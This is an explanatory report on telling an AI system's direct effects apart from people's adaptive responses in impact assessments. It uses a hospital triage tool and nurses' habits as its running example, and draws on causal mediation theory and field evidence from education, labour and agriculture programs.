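# Separating an AI system's direct side effects from society's adaptive responses to it

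## Side effects, adaptation and what an impact assessment compares

When an organization uses an AI system, harm can come from what the system does or from how people and institutions change their behavior in response to it. In hospital emergency departments, for example, nurses triage arriving patients, sorting them by urgency, and hospitals increasingly give them AI systems that recommend a priority for each patient. The 2026 study *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* points out that nurses decide whether to rely on a recommendation or override it, and remain accountable for the decision.

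Suppose such a tool ranks some seriously ill patients as able to wait. Nurses who check every recommendation against their own assessment will catch many of these errors, and the patients they miss will suffer from the tool's mistakes. If the nurses stop double-checking after some months of mostly sound recommendations, more errors will reach patients even though the tool's accuracy has not changed. This added harm comes from the change in the nurses' routine, and testing the software alone would not detect it.

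The repairs also differ. The developer can retrain the tool on more cases of the illnesses it misranks. Retraining won't restore the habit of checking, and may weaken it further, because a more accurate tool gives a busy nurse even less reason to look twice. To restore the habit, the hospital has to change how nurses work, for example by having them record their own judgment before the recommendation appears. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, suggest regular training sessions, or showing recommendations only for the decisions where people are most likely to find them helpful. A simple warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted in experiments with a fictitious medical diagnosis task.

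It is well established that wrong advice sways people. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how urgently remotely monitored patients needed care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 percent, even when the on-screen explanations did not support the prediction. But each participant saw only ten patients, which is hardly enough for a working routine to form, let alone deteriorate.

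An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes a little closer to the nurses' situation. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong; inexperienced ones rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The experiment did not, however, compare radiologists who had grown used to the system with those who had not. Such research is scarce. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with how users' behavior changes over repeated use.

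### What an impact assessment is

An AI impact assessment is a structured account, written before or during use, of what its writers expect an AI system to do to people and society. Planners have long used impact assessments to work out a project's environmental, social, health and economic effects before anyone decides on it, according to *General information* from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body. An AI assessment typically sets out the system's intended use and benefits, evaluates the risks and proposes ways to reduce them (*Impact Assessment Card*, 2025).

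ISO (2025), the international standards organization, addresses its guidance on impact assessments to any organization that develops, provides or uses AI systems, and recommends assessments at every stage from design to monitoring after release. European Union law requires certain organizations that deploy high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that these organizations should update the assessment after any material change in the model, the provider or the setting.

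The company that sells the triage tool and the hospital that installs it could each write an assessment. The company can test the tool's error rate on thousands of past cases, while the hospital can watch what its nurses do. Timing matters just as much, because anyone writing an assessment before installation has to forecast changes in the nurses' habits that can't be observed yet.

### Every effect is a comparison

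IAIA defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and what would happen without it. The situation without the action is the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe it once the action has taken place, so assessors have to estimate it or argue for it.

*Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a UK government guide for people who evaluate public policy, treats a before-and-after comparison as a weak estimate of the counterfactual, because any number of other things could have changed the outcome. If a hospital installs its triage tool in March and seriously ill patients wait a quarter less time by May, the tool may be the reason, or the flu season may have ended.

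Statisticians define an effect more carefully, using *potential outcomes*. For each person, they consider two possible results, one with the treatment and one without, and define the treatment's effect on that person as the difference between them. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, give the example of a patient with operable gallbladder cancer who may or may not receive chemotherapy. Doctors can see whether the patient survives under the option they chose, but can never see the result of the other. Researchers therefore compare averages across groups instead of measuring the effect on each individual. If chance alone decides who gets the treatment, the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without it.

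AI systems suit such trials because an organization can control who has access to software and when. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, tells evaluators to explore experiments before other methods, and to ask whether a pilot's findings will hold once people change their behavior over time. That question is hard to answer because the standard method assumes that one person's result does not depend on who else got the treatment. Ganguly and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in many controlled studies, but adaptation can violate it. If half the nurses in a department get the triage tool and the hospital then cuts a night shift because triage has sped up, both groups' patients wait longer for a doctor, and comparing the groups will not reveal the delay.

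Assessors also have to decide what "without the tool" means. The hospital might have carried on as before, or it might have spent the money on another nurse. A tool can improve on the old routine and still help less than the extra nurse would have. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which offers a scoring scheme for outside reviewers, calls for evidence that a system outperforms both the status quo and other alternatives.

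### The terms

A *side effect* is any effect a system has that is not part of the system's task. If a leaf blower wakes the neighbors while clearing a path, waking them is a side effect.

A *direct effect* is the change a system causes while a stated set of other people's responses stays fixed. For example, a new bypass around a town might shorten the drive to work by ten minutes if people keep making the same trips. That reduction is the bypass's direct effect.

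An *adaptive response* is a change in what people or institutions do because the system is in use, beyond acting on its output as they would have before. For example, once the bypass opens, some commuters stop taking the train and some families move farther out. In the emergency department, a nurse has adapted if she stops taking her second look because the tool is in use, but not if she weighs its recommendation with her usual care, even if it misleads her.

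The *total effect* is the difference between the world with the system and the world without it, including all responses to the system. If extra traffic on the bypass adds seven minutes back to the drive, the total effect is a saving of three minutes.

Economists make a similar distinction for markets. They calculate a *partial equilibrium effect* by holding prices and other people's behavior fixed, and a *general equilibrium effect* after prices and behavior have adjusted to one another. If one tenant gets an extra $100 a month for rent, she can move somewhere better while rents in the city stay the same. If every tenant in the city gets the same $100 and the number of apartments doesn't increase, landlords can raise rents, and many tenants will end up paying more for the home they already had.

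### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

An effect can be direct without being intended, though people often hear "direct" as "intended". Nobody wanted the triage tool's wrong rankings, but they are as direct as its right ones. A designer may also intend an adaptive response. A city that puts up a speed camera, for example, wants drivers to slow down, and the photographs are only a means to that.

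Timing also doesn't show whether an effect is adaptive. If an AI system misses a tumor on a scan, symptoms may take years to appear without anybody having changed a habit. An employer may freeze hiring in the week it announces a new system, before the system has done any work. Wang and Baiocchi separate time from adaptation by splitting the total effect of a decision aid into two parts that add up to it. The immediate part is what happens when someone uses the aid for the first time, and the habituation part is the difference that earlier use makes. If a triage tool helps nurses less in June than it did in January, the cause may be habituation, but it may also be that the nurses have become better at triage on their own, the mix of patients has changed, or beds have run short. Any of these other changes could alter the tool's effect even for a nurse who had never used it before.

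Finally, adaptation need not be harmful. An aid may lead to worse decisions at first and better ones later, as people learn when to trust it. For that pattern, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before anyone uses the aid on actual cases, or a simpler interface. The opposite pattern, an early benefit that fades, has at least two possible causes. Users may have come to accept whatever the aid recommends, or they may have tired of it and begun to ignore even its good advice. The numbers look alike in both cases, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out which has happened. They also propose measuring how people decide once the aid is gone. Nurses who have relied on a triage tool for a year might make worse decisions than before when it breaks down, or they might have learned from it and make better ones.

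Sometimes no adaptation shows up. The randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared consultations with and without the help of a medical chatbot. It found no significant differences in the doctors' clinical notes, including their diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. It is good evidence of that, but notes record what a doctor concluded, not how thoroughly the doctor checked, so doctors could check less without their notes changing.

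### What to count, and where

Records of past AI incidents give a rough idea of how much harm lies outside the systems themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. It traced 1,107 to the capabilities of the AI system, 472 to its interaction with people and 315 to its systemic effects on society. These groups don't correspond exactly to direct effects and adaptive responses. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice on the first day belongs to the interaction group but hasn't adapted to anything. The incidents also come from databases that depend on press coverage, and a car crash is more likely to make the news than a gradual decline in checking over a year. The true share of harm that comes through people's responses could therefore well be larger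 than these figures suggest.

Company disclosures are even more lopsided. Their filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies write these filings for investors, while impact assessments exist to cover harm to everyone else, so the gap doesn't show how well impact assessments work. It does suggest that harm spread across society tends to go unrecorded unless a form has a place for it.

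Many impact assessment forms group all effects together. *Impact Matters!* (2026), a method for reviewing AI projects that aim to serve the public interest, has auditors ask about potential harms and negative side effects in a single question. A hospital that answered with one overall figure could not tell whether its triage tool had no effect or gave good advice whose benefit was cancelled out because nurses became less vigilant, a problem the hospital could try to fix. If the hospital reported only the tool's own errors, it would leave out patients who were harmed because nobody checked. If it attributed every later change in the department to the tool, the developer would be held responsible for the hospital's own decision to cut a night shift. Assessors therefore have to decide which effects to count, and which of those to attribute to the system and which to people's responses to it.

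## What counts as a direct effect

To work out a system's direct effect, an assessor has to hold people's responses fixed, which means deciding whose responses to hold and at what level. Those choices can determine whether a tool appears harmful or helpful. In the triage example, suppose a hospital knew how many ranking errors per 10,000 patients would go uncaught under four conditions (the numbers are invented). "Checking" means that nurses take a second look at each patient before assigning a priority, with or without the tool.

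| | Nurses check | Nurses don't check |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 160 |
| Tool | 70 | 110 |

Before the hospital installed the tool, its nurses checked for errors and 100 got through. Now the hospital has the tool, the nurses no longer check, and 110 get through, so the total effect is 10 more errors. The hospital's records contain only these two numbers. Every attempt to separate the tool's effect from the nurses' depends on the other two, which are 70 errors with both the tool and checking and 160 with neither. Those situations never arose at the hospital.

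### Three effects and their formulas

James Robins and Sander Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992, according to *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021). The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it a general mathematical form and its more common name, the "natural" direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) distinguishes it from a "controlled" direct effect.

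In the formulas, *A* is 1 if the hospital uses the tool and 0 if it doesn't. *M* is the human response, here whether a nurse checks. *Y*(*a*, *m*) is the number of errors a nurse would make per 10,000 patients with *A* set to *a* and *M* set to *m*, so *Y*(1, check) is 70. *M*(0) is what the nurse would do without the tool, and *M*(1) is what she would do with it. *E* is the average over all nurses.

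The *controlled direct effect* compares having the tool with not having it while everyone's response stays at one chosen level:

CDE(*m*) = *E*[*Y*(1, *m*) − *Y*(0, *m*)]

Each level of response has its own controlled direct effect. The effect is 30 fewer errors (70 − 100) if all nurses check and 50 fewer (110 − 160) if none do.

The *natural direct effect* leaves each person's response where it would have been without the tool:

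NDE = *E*[*Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))]

These nurses would have gone on checking, so it is again 30 fewer errors.

The *natural indirect effect* keeps the tool in place and changes only the response:

NIE = *E*[*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))]

That is 110 − 70, or 40 more errors. The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total of +10, but there is no controlled indirect effect to add to the controlled direct effect. An assessor can block the route through the nurses by fixing how much they check, but no level of checking blocks the tool's direct route.

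The controlled and natural direct effects agree here only because all the nurses behave alike. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug. Without the drug he takes no aspirin, and holding his aspirin at that level gives a natural direct effect of zero. If a doctor puts him on aspirin whether or not he takes the drug, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect is positive. A hospital that can order every nurse to check needs the controlled effect. The natural effect is what the tool would do if nobody's habits changed, even if those habits vary from nurse to nurse.

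The direct effect is useful partly because it can carry over from one place to another. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which also cause clots. The pill's total effect depends on how likely its users are to become pregnant, and therefore on things like marriage patterns, while its direct effect on the blood doesn't. Similarly, a triage tool may produce the same rankings at two hospitals with similar patients, while the nurses at each develop quite different habits in response.

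### Two ways to divide ten errors

The hospital can explain its 10 extra errors in two ways, depending on which change it imagines came first. If the tool arrived before the nurses stopped checking, the tool removed 30 errors (from 100 to 70) and the end of checking added 40 (from 70 to 110). If the nurses stopped checking first, that added 60 errors (from 100 to 160) and the tool then removed 50 (from 160 to 110). Both accounts use the same four numbers correctly and arrive at a net increase of 10. Robins and colleagues give the general formula for each.

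The accounts differ by 20 because the tool and the nurses' checking catch some of the same errors. With neither in place, 160 errors get through. Checking alone removes 60 and the tool alone removes 50, but together they remove 90 instead of 110, because either one would catch the same 20. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, calculated from the table as 110 − 70 − 160 + 100 = −20. When the nurses stop checking, the tool still catches those 20 errors. This appears as a smaller loss from the nurses' lapse in the tool-first account (40 instead of 60) and as a larger gain from the tool in the habits-first account (50 instead of 30).

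No further data can show which account is right. An assessor could split the 20 evenly, reporting 40 errors removed and 50 added, but that would only be a convention. Pearl measures both parts from the situation without the tool, which gives −30 and +60. These add up to +30, while the true total is +10, and the interaction accounts for the difference. Pearl proves that parts measured this way do add up to the total in linear models, where the tool would remove the same number of errors whatever the nurses did.

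The ambiguity leaves room for self-serving reports. A vendor would rather say that its tool prevents 50 errors, and a hospital manager would rather say that the lapse in checking causes only 40. Both figures are defensible, but adding them gives a net decrease of 10 errors, when patients actually suffered 10 more.

The disagreement almost disappears when the effect is measured in percentages. The tool cuts errors by 30% when nurses check and by 31% when they don't, so the percentage hardly depends on which came first. Pearl allows for ratios, though differences are by far the more common measure. Percentages don't help much when a hospital wants to know how many patients were harmed, and it is better off publishing all four numbers.

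### Whose responses stay fixed

So far only the nurses have responded. Suppose patients also learn which complaints the tool ranks as urgent and start to mention them whether or not they have them, which adds 5 errors. The hospital then cuts a night shift because triage has sped up, and the remaining nurses, now tired, make 15 more errors. The size of the tool's direct effect now depends on whose behavior the assessor assumes is unchanged.

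| Whose responses stay fixed | Change in errors |
|---|---|
| Everyone's | −30 |
| Everyone's but the nurses' | +10 |
| Only the hospital's | +15 |
| No one's | +30 |

The last row is the total effect. Each of the other rows is a valid direct effect for some purpose. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model needs the −30, because retraining can change only what the tool gets right or wrong. A hospital manager who has already promised to keep the night shift needs the +15. Someone who reads only that "the direct effect is +10" can't tell whether the software is at fault.

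When a system works by giving advice, an assessor must choose carefully which human responses to hold fixed. Suppose a nurse follows a wrong recommendation on the tool's first day. If *M* stood for the priority she gives the patient, the tool could have no direct effect with *M* held fixed, because its recommendation affects the patient only through her decision. *M* has to stand for how she handles recommendations, such as how closely she checks them, so that an error she makes despite her usual care counts as direct.

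What "usual care" means is less clear for someone who has never used such a tool. One possible benchmark is how she treats a suggestion from a colleague with a similar record. If she trusts the software more than she would trust that colleague, the extra trust is an adaptive response, even though she had it on the first day.

A trainee who relies on the tool and never learns to triage without it poses a different problem, because she doesn't visibly change. Suppose that, working alone, she makes 300 errors per 10,000 patients when she starts, and that a year of practice without the tool would have reduced this to 120. If the tool breaks down after a year and she still makes 300, she is no worse than on her first day, but she makes 180 more errors than she would have with *M*(0), the skill she would have had by then without the tool. The extra errors come from an adaptive response, because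 she practiced less with the tool available. When a response would have changed over time anyway, assessors should therefore hold it at the level it would have reached without the tool, which may be far from its level on the day of installation.

A third case is a rival developer who copies the triage tool and sells a worse version to other hospitals. The copy harms patients who were never exposed to the original. If the assessor holds the rival's behavior fixed, these injuries are excluded from the original's direct effect, but they still belong to its total effect unless the rival would have built such a tool anyway. Pearl mentions a firm deciding whether to hide a decision from a competitor. The firm has to estimate the natural direct effect, which is what the decision would achieve if the competitor didn't react. The patients' injuries are also a direct effect of the rival's own product,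 however, and anyone who added up the two companies' assessments would count those patients twice.

### The cross-world assumption

In the simple version of the example, every nurse checks before the tool arrives and none does afterward. Real nurses differ, and the natural effects then depend on a quantity nobody can observe. This quantity, *Y*(1, *M*(0)), is the number of errors a nurse would make with the tool if she checked as much as she would have without it. To observe it, the hospital would have to record how she works without the tool, go back in time, and have her work with the tool while repeating the same checking behavior. Statisticians call such a quantity *cross-world* because it combines two situations that cannot both happen.

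Researchers usually get around this with an assumption. Once they have allowed for known differences between nurses, such as experience, they assume that how much a nurse would check without the tool says nothing more about how many errors she would make with it at any given level of checking. If that is true, and nothing unmeasured distorts the comparisons between nurses, the *mediation formula* gives the missing average:

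*E*[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] = Σₘ *E*[*Y* | *A* = 1, *M* = *m*] × *P*(*M* = *m* | *A* = 0)

To calculate the natural direct effect, researchers first average the number of errors with the tool across levels of checking, weighting each level by how common it is without the tool. If 80% of nurses would check without the tool, this average is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 110, or 78 errors. Without the tool, the same nurses would make 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 160, or 112 errors. The natural direct effect is the difference, 34 fewer errors, which is a weighted average of the two controlled effects of 30 and 50.

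An experiment that randomly assigned both the tool and the checking would remove the ordinary distortions, but it could not guarantee that the cross-world assumption holds. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the resulting objections. The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin objected in 2002 that no experiment could produce quantities like *Y*(1, *M*(0)). The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some observation could refute it, so a strict follower of his would class natural effects as metaphysics.

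Philip Dawid, another statistician, had gone further in 2000 and called even ordinary potential outcomes metaphysical, because nobody sees both for the same person. Ding accepts this for claims about how the two outcomes are related in one person. But a trial can refute claims about the average outcome with treatment or the average without it, and ordinary treatment effects depend only on those averages. Ding's defense doesn't extend to *Y*(1, *M*(0)), because no trial can estimate even its average without a further assumption.

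The assumption can also fail without being detectable in the data. Robins and colleagues demonstrate this with two imagined studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in a place where local shops already sell it. People outside a trial choose whether to take the drug. The trial assigns it at random and also gives participants access to a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. People who are more willing to accept medical care are more likely to take the drug outside the trial and to use the clinic inside it.

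Within either setting, comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't is fair, because readiness doesn't affect who gets the drug inside the trial and, without a clinic, can't affect anyone's sight outside it. But the people who would choose the drug outside the trial are the same people who would look after their eyes better inside it, which the assumption rules out. Even an experiment that randomly assigned both the setting and the drug wouldn't reveal the problem. In a hospital, the same conscientious nurses might check when there is no tool and read the tool's explanations when there is one.

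Researchers who reject the assumption can accept a range of possible values or use *interventional effects*, which replace each nurse's own *M*(0) with a level of checking drawn at random from what similar nurses do without the tool. Researchers then don't need to know what a particular nurse would have done, but Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* that these effects were not designed to add up to the total effect.

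Robins and colleagues prefer to split the treatment into components. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. Then the part of smoking's effect that doesn't go through blood pressure is the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. A trial can measure that effect once such cigarettes exist. A hospital could try to split its triage tool into the recommendations and the nurses' knowledge of where they come from. It might mix the tool's rankings with a colleague's without labeling them, so that nurses had less reason to change how they check.

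### Holding responses fixed in the field

Controlling what people know, or when they learn it, is a practical way to hold their responses constant. Das, Dercon and colleagues (2013), in *School Inputs, Household Substitution, and Test Scores*, used the timing of a school grant in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. A lottery picked 100 of 200 rural government schools to receive about $3 per pupil in each of two years for things pupils use directly. The schools mostly bought notebooks, writing materials, workbooks and classroom materials such as charts, and parents could have bought many of these themselves.

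The grant was a surprise in the first year and arrived about two months into the school year, when families had already done most of their shopping. In the second year parents expected it, and field reports describe many of them waiting to see what the school would provide. Household spending on education didn't change significantly in the first year, but in the second it fell by an estimated 76 cents per dollar of the grant, and the data are consistent with families having offset the whole grant.

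Test scores were consistent with this. After the year of the surprise grant, pupils in the grant schools scored 0.09 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.08 higher in language than pupils in the other schools, a small gain. The expected grant in the second year added an estimated 0.02 across the two subjects, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Das and colleagues call the first result a "production function" effect, which holds the family's contribution constant, and the second a "policy" effect, which includes families' adjustments. In this report's terms, the first is a direct effect and the second is a total effect.

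The evidence on spending is stronger than the evidence on scores. The uncertainty range for the second-year estimate, −0.06 to +0.10, includes the first year's gain, so the scores alone don't prove that the grant stopped working. The surprise grant also always came before the expected one, so something else might have changed between the years. The researchers checked several possibilities and found that schools bought much the same things both times and teachers were absent no more often. Other programs in the same project, such as an extra teacher or performance pay, had larger effects after two years than after one, so it is unlikely that the novelty had worn off.

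In Zambia, Das and colleagues could compare expected and unexpected school funding in the same year. The government gave every school a well-publicized grant of $600 to $650 regardless of size, so small schools got much more per pupil than large ones. Across 171 schools, pupils learned no faster where the grant per pupil was larger. A survey of 540 households near 34 remote schools may explain why. Families spent less of their own money where the grant per pupil was larger, which almost completely offset the differences in funding. Fewer than a quarter of schools also received unpredictable, discretionary money from their districts, typically just under $3 per pupil. Pupils at these schools gained an extra 0.10 standard deviations in both English and mathematics. However, officials did not choose these schools at random and may have favored ones that were about to improve anyway.

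The expected grants left families with more money for other things, a benefit that test scores don't measure. But an official who had seen only the results for expected grants might have concluded that notebooks don't help children learn.

The Indian parents cut back because the grant replaced something they had been buying. People may also do more in response to a program, and their extra effort can be mistaken for the program's own effect. Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, tested for this with cowpea farmers in Tanzania. They randomly divided 583 households into four groups. In an open trial, farmers knew whether they were getting modern or traditional seed. In a double-blind trial, neither the farmers nor the people who handed out the seed knew which kind it was. The shops' modern seed was dusted with purple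 powder, so the researchers dusted the traditional seed too. In the blind groups, 96% of farmers said they couldn't tell which kind they had received.

| Average harvest (kg) | Modern seed | Traditional seed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers knew the type | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Farmers didn't know | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Modern seed appeared to raise harvests by 36% in the open trial, but in the blind trial the difference was half a kilogram and not statistically significant. The farmers who knew they had traditional seed stood out. They planted it on smaller plots, averaging 284 square meters against 349 in the blind groups, which left the plants more crowded. Bulte and colleagues concluded that the whole gain in the open trial came from what farmers did. Plot size, soil quality and hours of labor explained little of it, so most of the difference came from behavior that the researchers hadn't recorded.

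That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With only about 80 harvests per group and large differences between farms, the blind trial can't exclude an advantage for modern seed as big as the one in the open trial. The key comparison, between farmers who knew they had traditional seed and farmers who unknowingly had it, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also have no harvest figures for 260 of the 583 households, mostly because those households never planted the seed. When Bulte and colleagues counted households that didn't plant or harvest as zero harvests, the gap between the two traditional-seed groups shrank to 17% and could easily have been due to chance.

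In the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, the economist Berk Özler had raised this problem about a 2012 draft. He also suspected that the purple powder led farmers in the blind groups to think they had modern seed. If so, the blind trial held effort fixed close to the level farmers give modern seed, and measured only one of several possible controlled effects. The result might have been different if all the farmers had believed they had traditional seed.

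Özler's other objection was that no government would hand out seed without telling farmers what it was. The open trial therefore gives the more useful estimate for a program among the same farmers, since it includes the effect of their effort. But a government elsewhere, whose farmers distrust new seed or have no good land to spare for it, would need to know how much of the extra harvest came from the seed itself.

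## Partial and general equilibrium effects in tested social programs

The farmers in the Tanzanian trial responded only to their own seed. If a government gave modern seed to every cowpea farmer, the larger harvest might push down the price of cowpeas, and some farmers would then earn less per kilogram or switch to another crop. A trial with a few hundred households can't measure this effect, because their harvests are too small to change the price. Economists have estimated these wider effects for tuition subsidies, job counseling, cash aid and public employment. The effects cancelled nearly all of the apparent benefit in some of these programs and produced most of it in others.

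### How wages can undo a tuition subsidy

Suppose a government wants to know how many more people would go to college if it cut tuition by $500. The usual method is to compare places with different tuition, estimate how enrollment varies with price, and apply the result to the whole country. *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) tested this method on a model of the US economy in the mid-1980s. If wages stay at their old level, the tuition cut raises college attendance by 5.3%. Once wages adjust, it raises attendance by 0.46%. In the model, 447 of every 1,000 people go to college without the cut, so it would draw in about 24 more if wages stayed fixed and about 2 more once they adjusted.

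The difference arises because people go to college partly for the higher pay. When more workers have degrees, employers can offer graduates less, while workers without degrees become scarcer and earn more. The pay gap narrows, which weakens the incentive to enroll.

How quickly the wage gap between graduates and other workers narrows depends on how easily employers can replace one with the other. An estimate in a companion paper by Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1999), *Human Capital Formation and General Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, implies that a 1% increase in college labor relative to high-school labor lowers its relative wage by about 0.7%. If 24 extra people per 1,000 enrolled every year, the ratio of graduates to other workers would eventually rise by about 10%, and graduates' relative wage would fall by roughly 6%. Over a career, a graduate would lose far more from that fall than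 the subsidy is worth, so most of the 24 would not enroll.

This happens at once only if students expect wages to fall. Graduates' pay depends on how many people of all ages have degrees, so a few larger classes hardly change it at first. In the model, students who expect today's wages to last see a cheaper degree with the same reward, and nearly as many enroll as in the fixed-wage calculation. If students foresee the fall in wages, fewer enroll from the start, and even the short-run effect is very small.

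Real eighteen-year-olds probably can't forecast wages over a forty-year career, so the short-run response may well be large. If it is, an evaluator who counted enrollments in the first few years would confirm the 5.3% estimate, and the extra students would discover the lower wages only after graduating.

All of these results come from simulations, because researchers can't run a controlled trial on an entire national economy. Heckman and colleagues fitted the model to data on American wages, schooling and capital. The gap between the two estimates remained large when they changed the tax schedule or let the cost of tuition rise with enrollment. But those checks did not change the model's basic structure, including its division of all workers into two kinds, so we can be more confident in the direction of the result than in its exact size.

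The companion paper applies the same model to two income tax reforms. Each would replace a progressive tax and raise the same revenue.

| Simulated policy | Change in college attendance, wages and interest rates fixed | Change after both adjust |
|---|---|---|
| $500 tuition subsidy | +5.3% | +0.46% |
| Flat tax on earnings | +18.79% | +0.26% |
| Flat tax on consumption | −12.18% | +0.13% |

A flat tax on earnings lets graduates keep more of their higher pay, which makes college more attractive. As more people enroll, graduates' wages fall a little. Interest rates also rise, which makes earnings decades away worth less today. Together, these changes offset nearly all of the tax's effect on enrollment.

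The consumption tax works differently because it ends the tax on investment income. If interest rates stay fixed, the after-tax return on savings rises by 17.65%, saving becomes a better choice than paying for college, and attendance is predicted to fall by 12%. But when everyone saves more, the additional capital lowers interest rates, and the after-tax return rises by only 3.31%. The extra capital also makes workers more productive and raises wages for both graduates and non-graduates. With these effects included, predicted attendance is practically unchanged.

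Wage changes also affect people who don't change their plans. To show these effects more clearly, Heckman and colleagues simulated a much larger subsidy of $5,000. People who would have gone to college anyway lost about $18,200 in after-tax lifetime earnings, because graduates' wages fell and taxes rose to pay for the subsidy, but the subsidy left them $420 ahead overall. People who stayed out of college either way paid higher taxes but earned higher wages, for a net loss of $24. A few people who would have gone to college, about 3 in 1,000, decided against it.

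An evaluator would normally use people who didn't change their behavior as a comparison group. Here the subsidy changes their wages too, so they can't show what would have happened without it.

### Job counseling that moves people up the queue

A French government program let researchers measure something similar in the field. From 2007, the government paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Each job seeker was supposed to meet an assigned caseworker every week. The agencies could earn up to €2,100 per client, three-quarters of which depended on the client finding a lasting job and staying employed.

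In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) sorted 235 local employment areas into groups of five similar ones and drew lots to decide whether agencies in each area would offer the program to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of eligible job seekers. They used a second lottery to choose which individuals would receive the offer. They could then compare people who received no offer in areas where others did to people in areas where nobody received one.

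Among people who were out of work at the start, those offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than those in the same areas who weren't offered it. Most evaluations would have made only this comparison. But the people who weren't offered the program were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than their counterparts in areas with no program, which accounts for most of the 2.5-point gap. The offer therefore made people only 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than if the program hadn't existed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

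Only 43% of these job seekers accepted the offer. The rest faced stronger competition without getting any help, which is one reason the average gain from an offer was so small. Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 of every 1,000 participants found a stable job because of the program. For every 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 other eligible job seekers in the same areas, and they estimate that 48 of these missed out on a stable job as a result. The net loss is 12 jobs per 1,000 participants, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero or a small gain.

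An evaluator who ignored displacement would have counted 57 new jobs per 1,000 participants. At an extra cost of €585 per participant, each job cost about €10,000, and people found that work an average of four months earlier. With displacement included, the spending produced no improvement. The calculation assumes that without the program, participants would have suffered as much from the competition as everyone else. People who seek help may have the most to lose from competition, in which case the program did less for them than the estimate suggests.

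There is some evidence of displacement, but it is uneven. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. It appeared only among men, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't explain. They also couldn't show that the harm grew as agencies helped more people. This may be because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the treated share of graduates from 25% to 75% extended help to less than another 10% of young job seekers.

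The results from weak labor markets are more convincing because the researchers' theory predicted them. In areas of high unemployment during the 2008 recession, job seekers who were not offered the program were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a stable job than similar people in areas without it. In other areas, the program did them no detectable harm. By twelve months, people who had been offered the program no longer had an advantage in any area. The program seems mostly to have helped some people find work sooner by making others wait longer.

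Standard theories of unemployment don't predict this, because in them employers open more vacancies when good candidates are easier to find, until there are enough jobs for everyone who is searching harder. Crépon and colleagues use a theory in which each additional worker is worth less to the employer, so vacancies don't keep up. During a recession, employers want few workers however well people search, so better preparation mostly decides who gets the job.

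Displacement therefore doesn't require anyone to adapt. When an employer with one vacancy picks the better-prepared applicant, as usual, the other applicant loses out. This harm occurs even if employers' hiring habits and the number of vacancies stay fixed, so it is a direct effect that spills over to a bystander. Employers would adapt by creating more vacancies, which would reduce the harm.

### Cash and jobs that spread

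Cash aid can help people who don't receive any. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied a program in which the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya. This was three-quarters of what a recipient household normally spent in a year. In the twelve months when the program paid out the most, the transfers equaled more than 15% of annual economic output in the villages that received them.

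The study covered 653 villages. A lottery put small clusters of villages into a high group, where two-thirds of villages received transfers, or a low group, where one-third did. A second lottery picked the villages that received them. In those villages, all households with thatched roofs qualified, about a third of the population.

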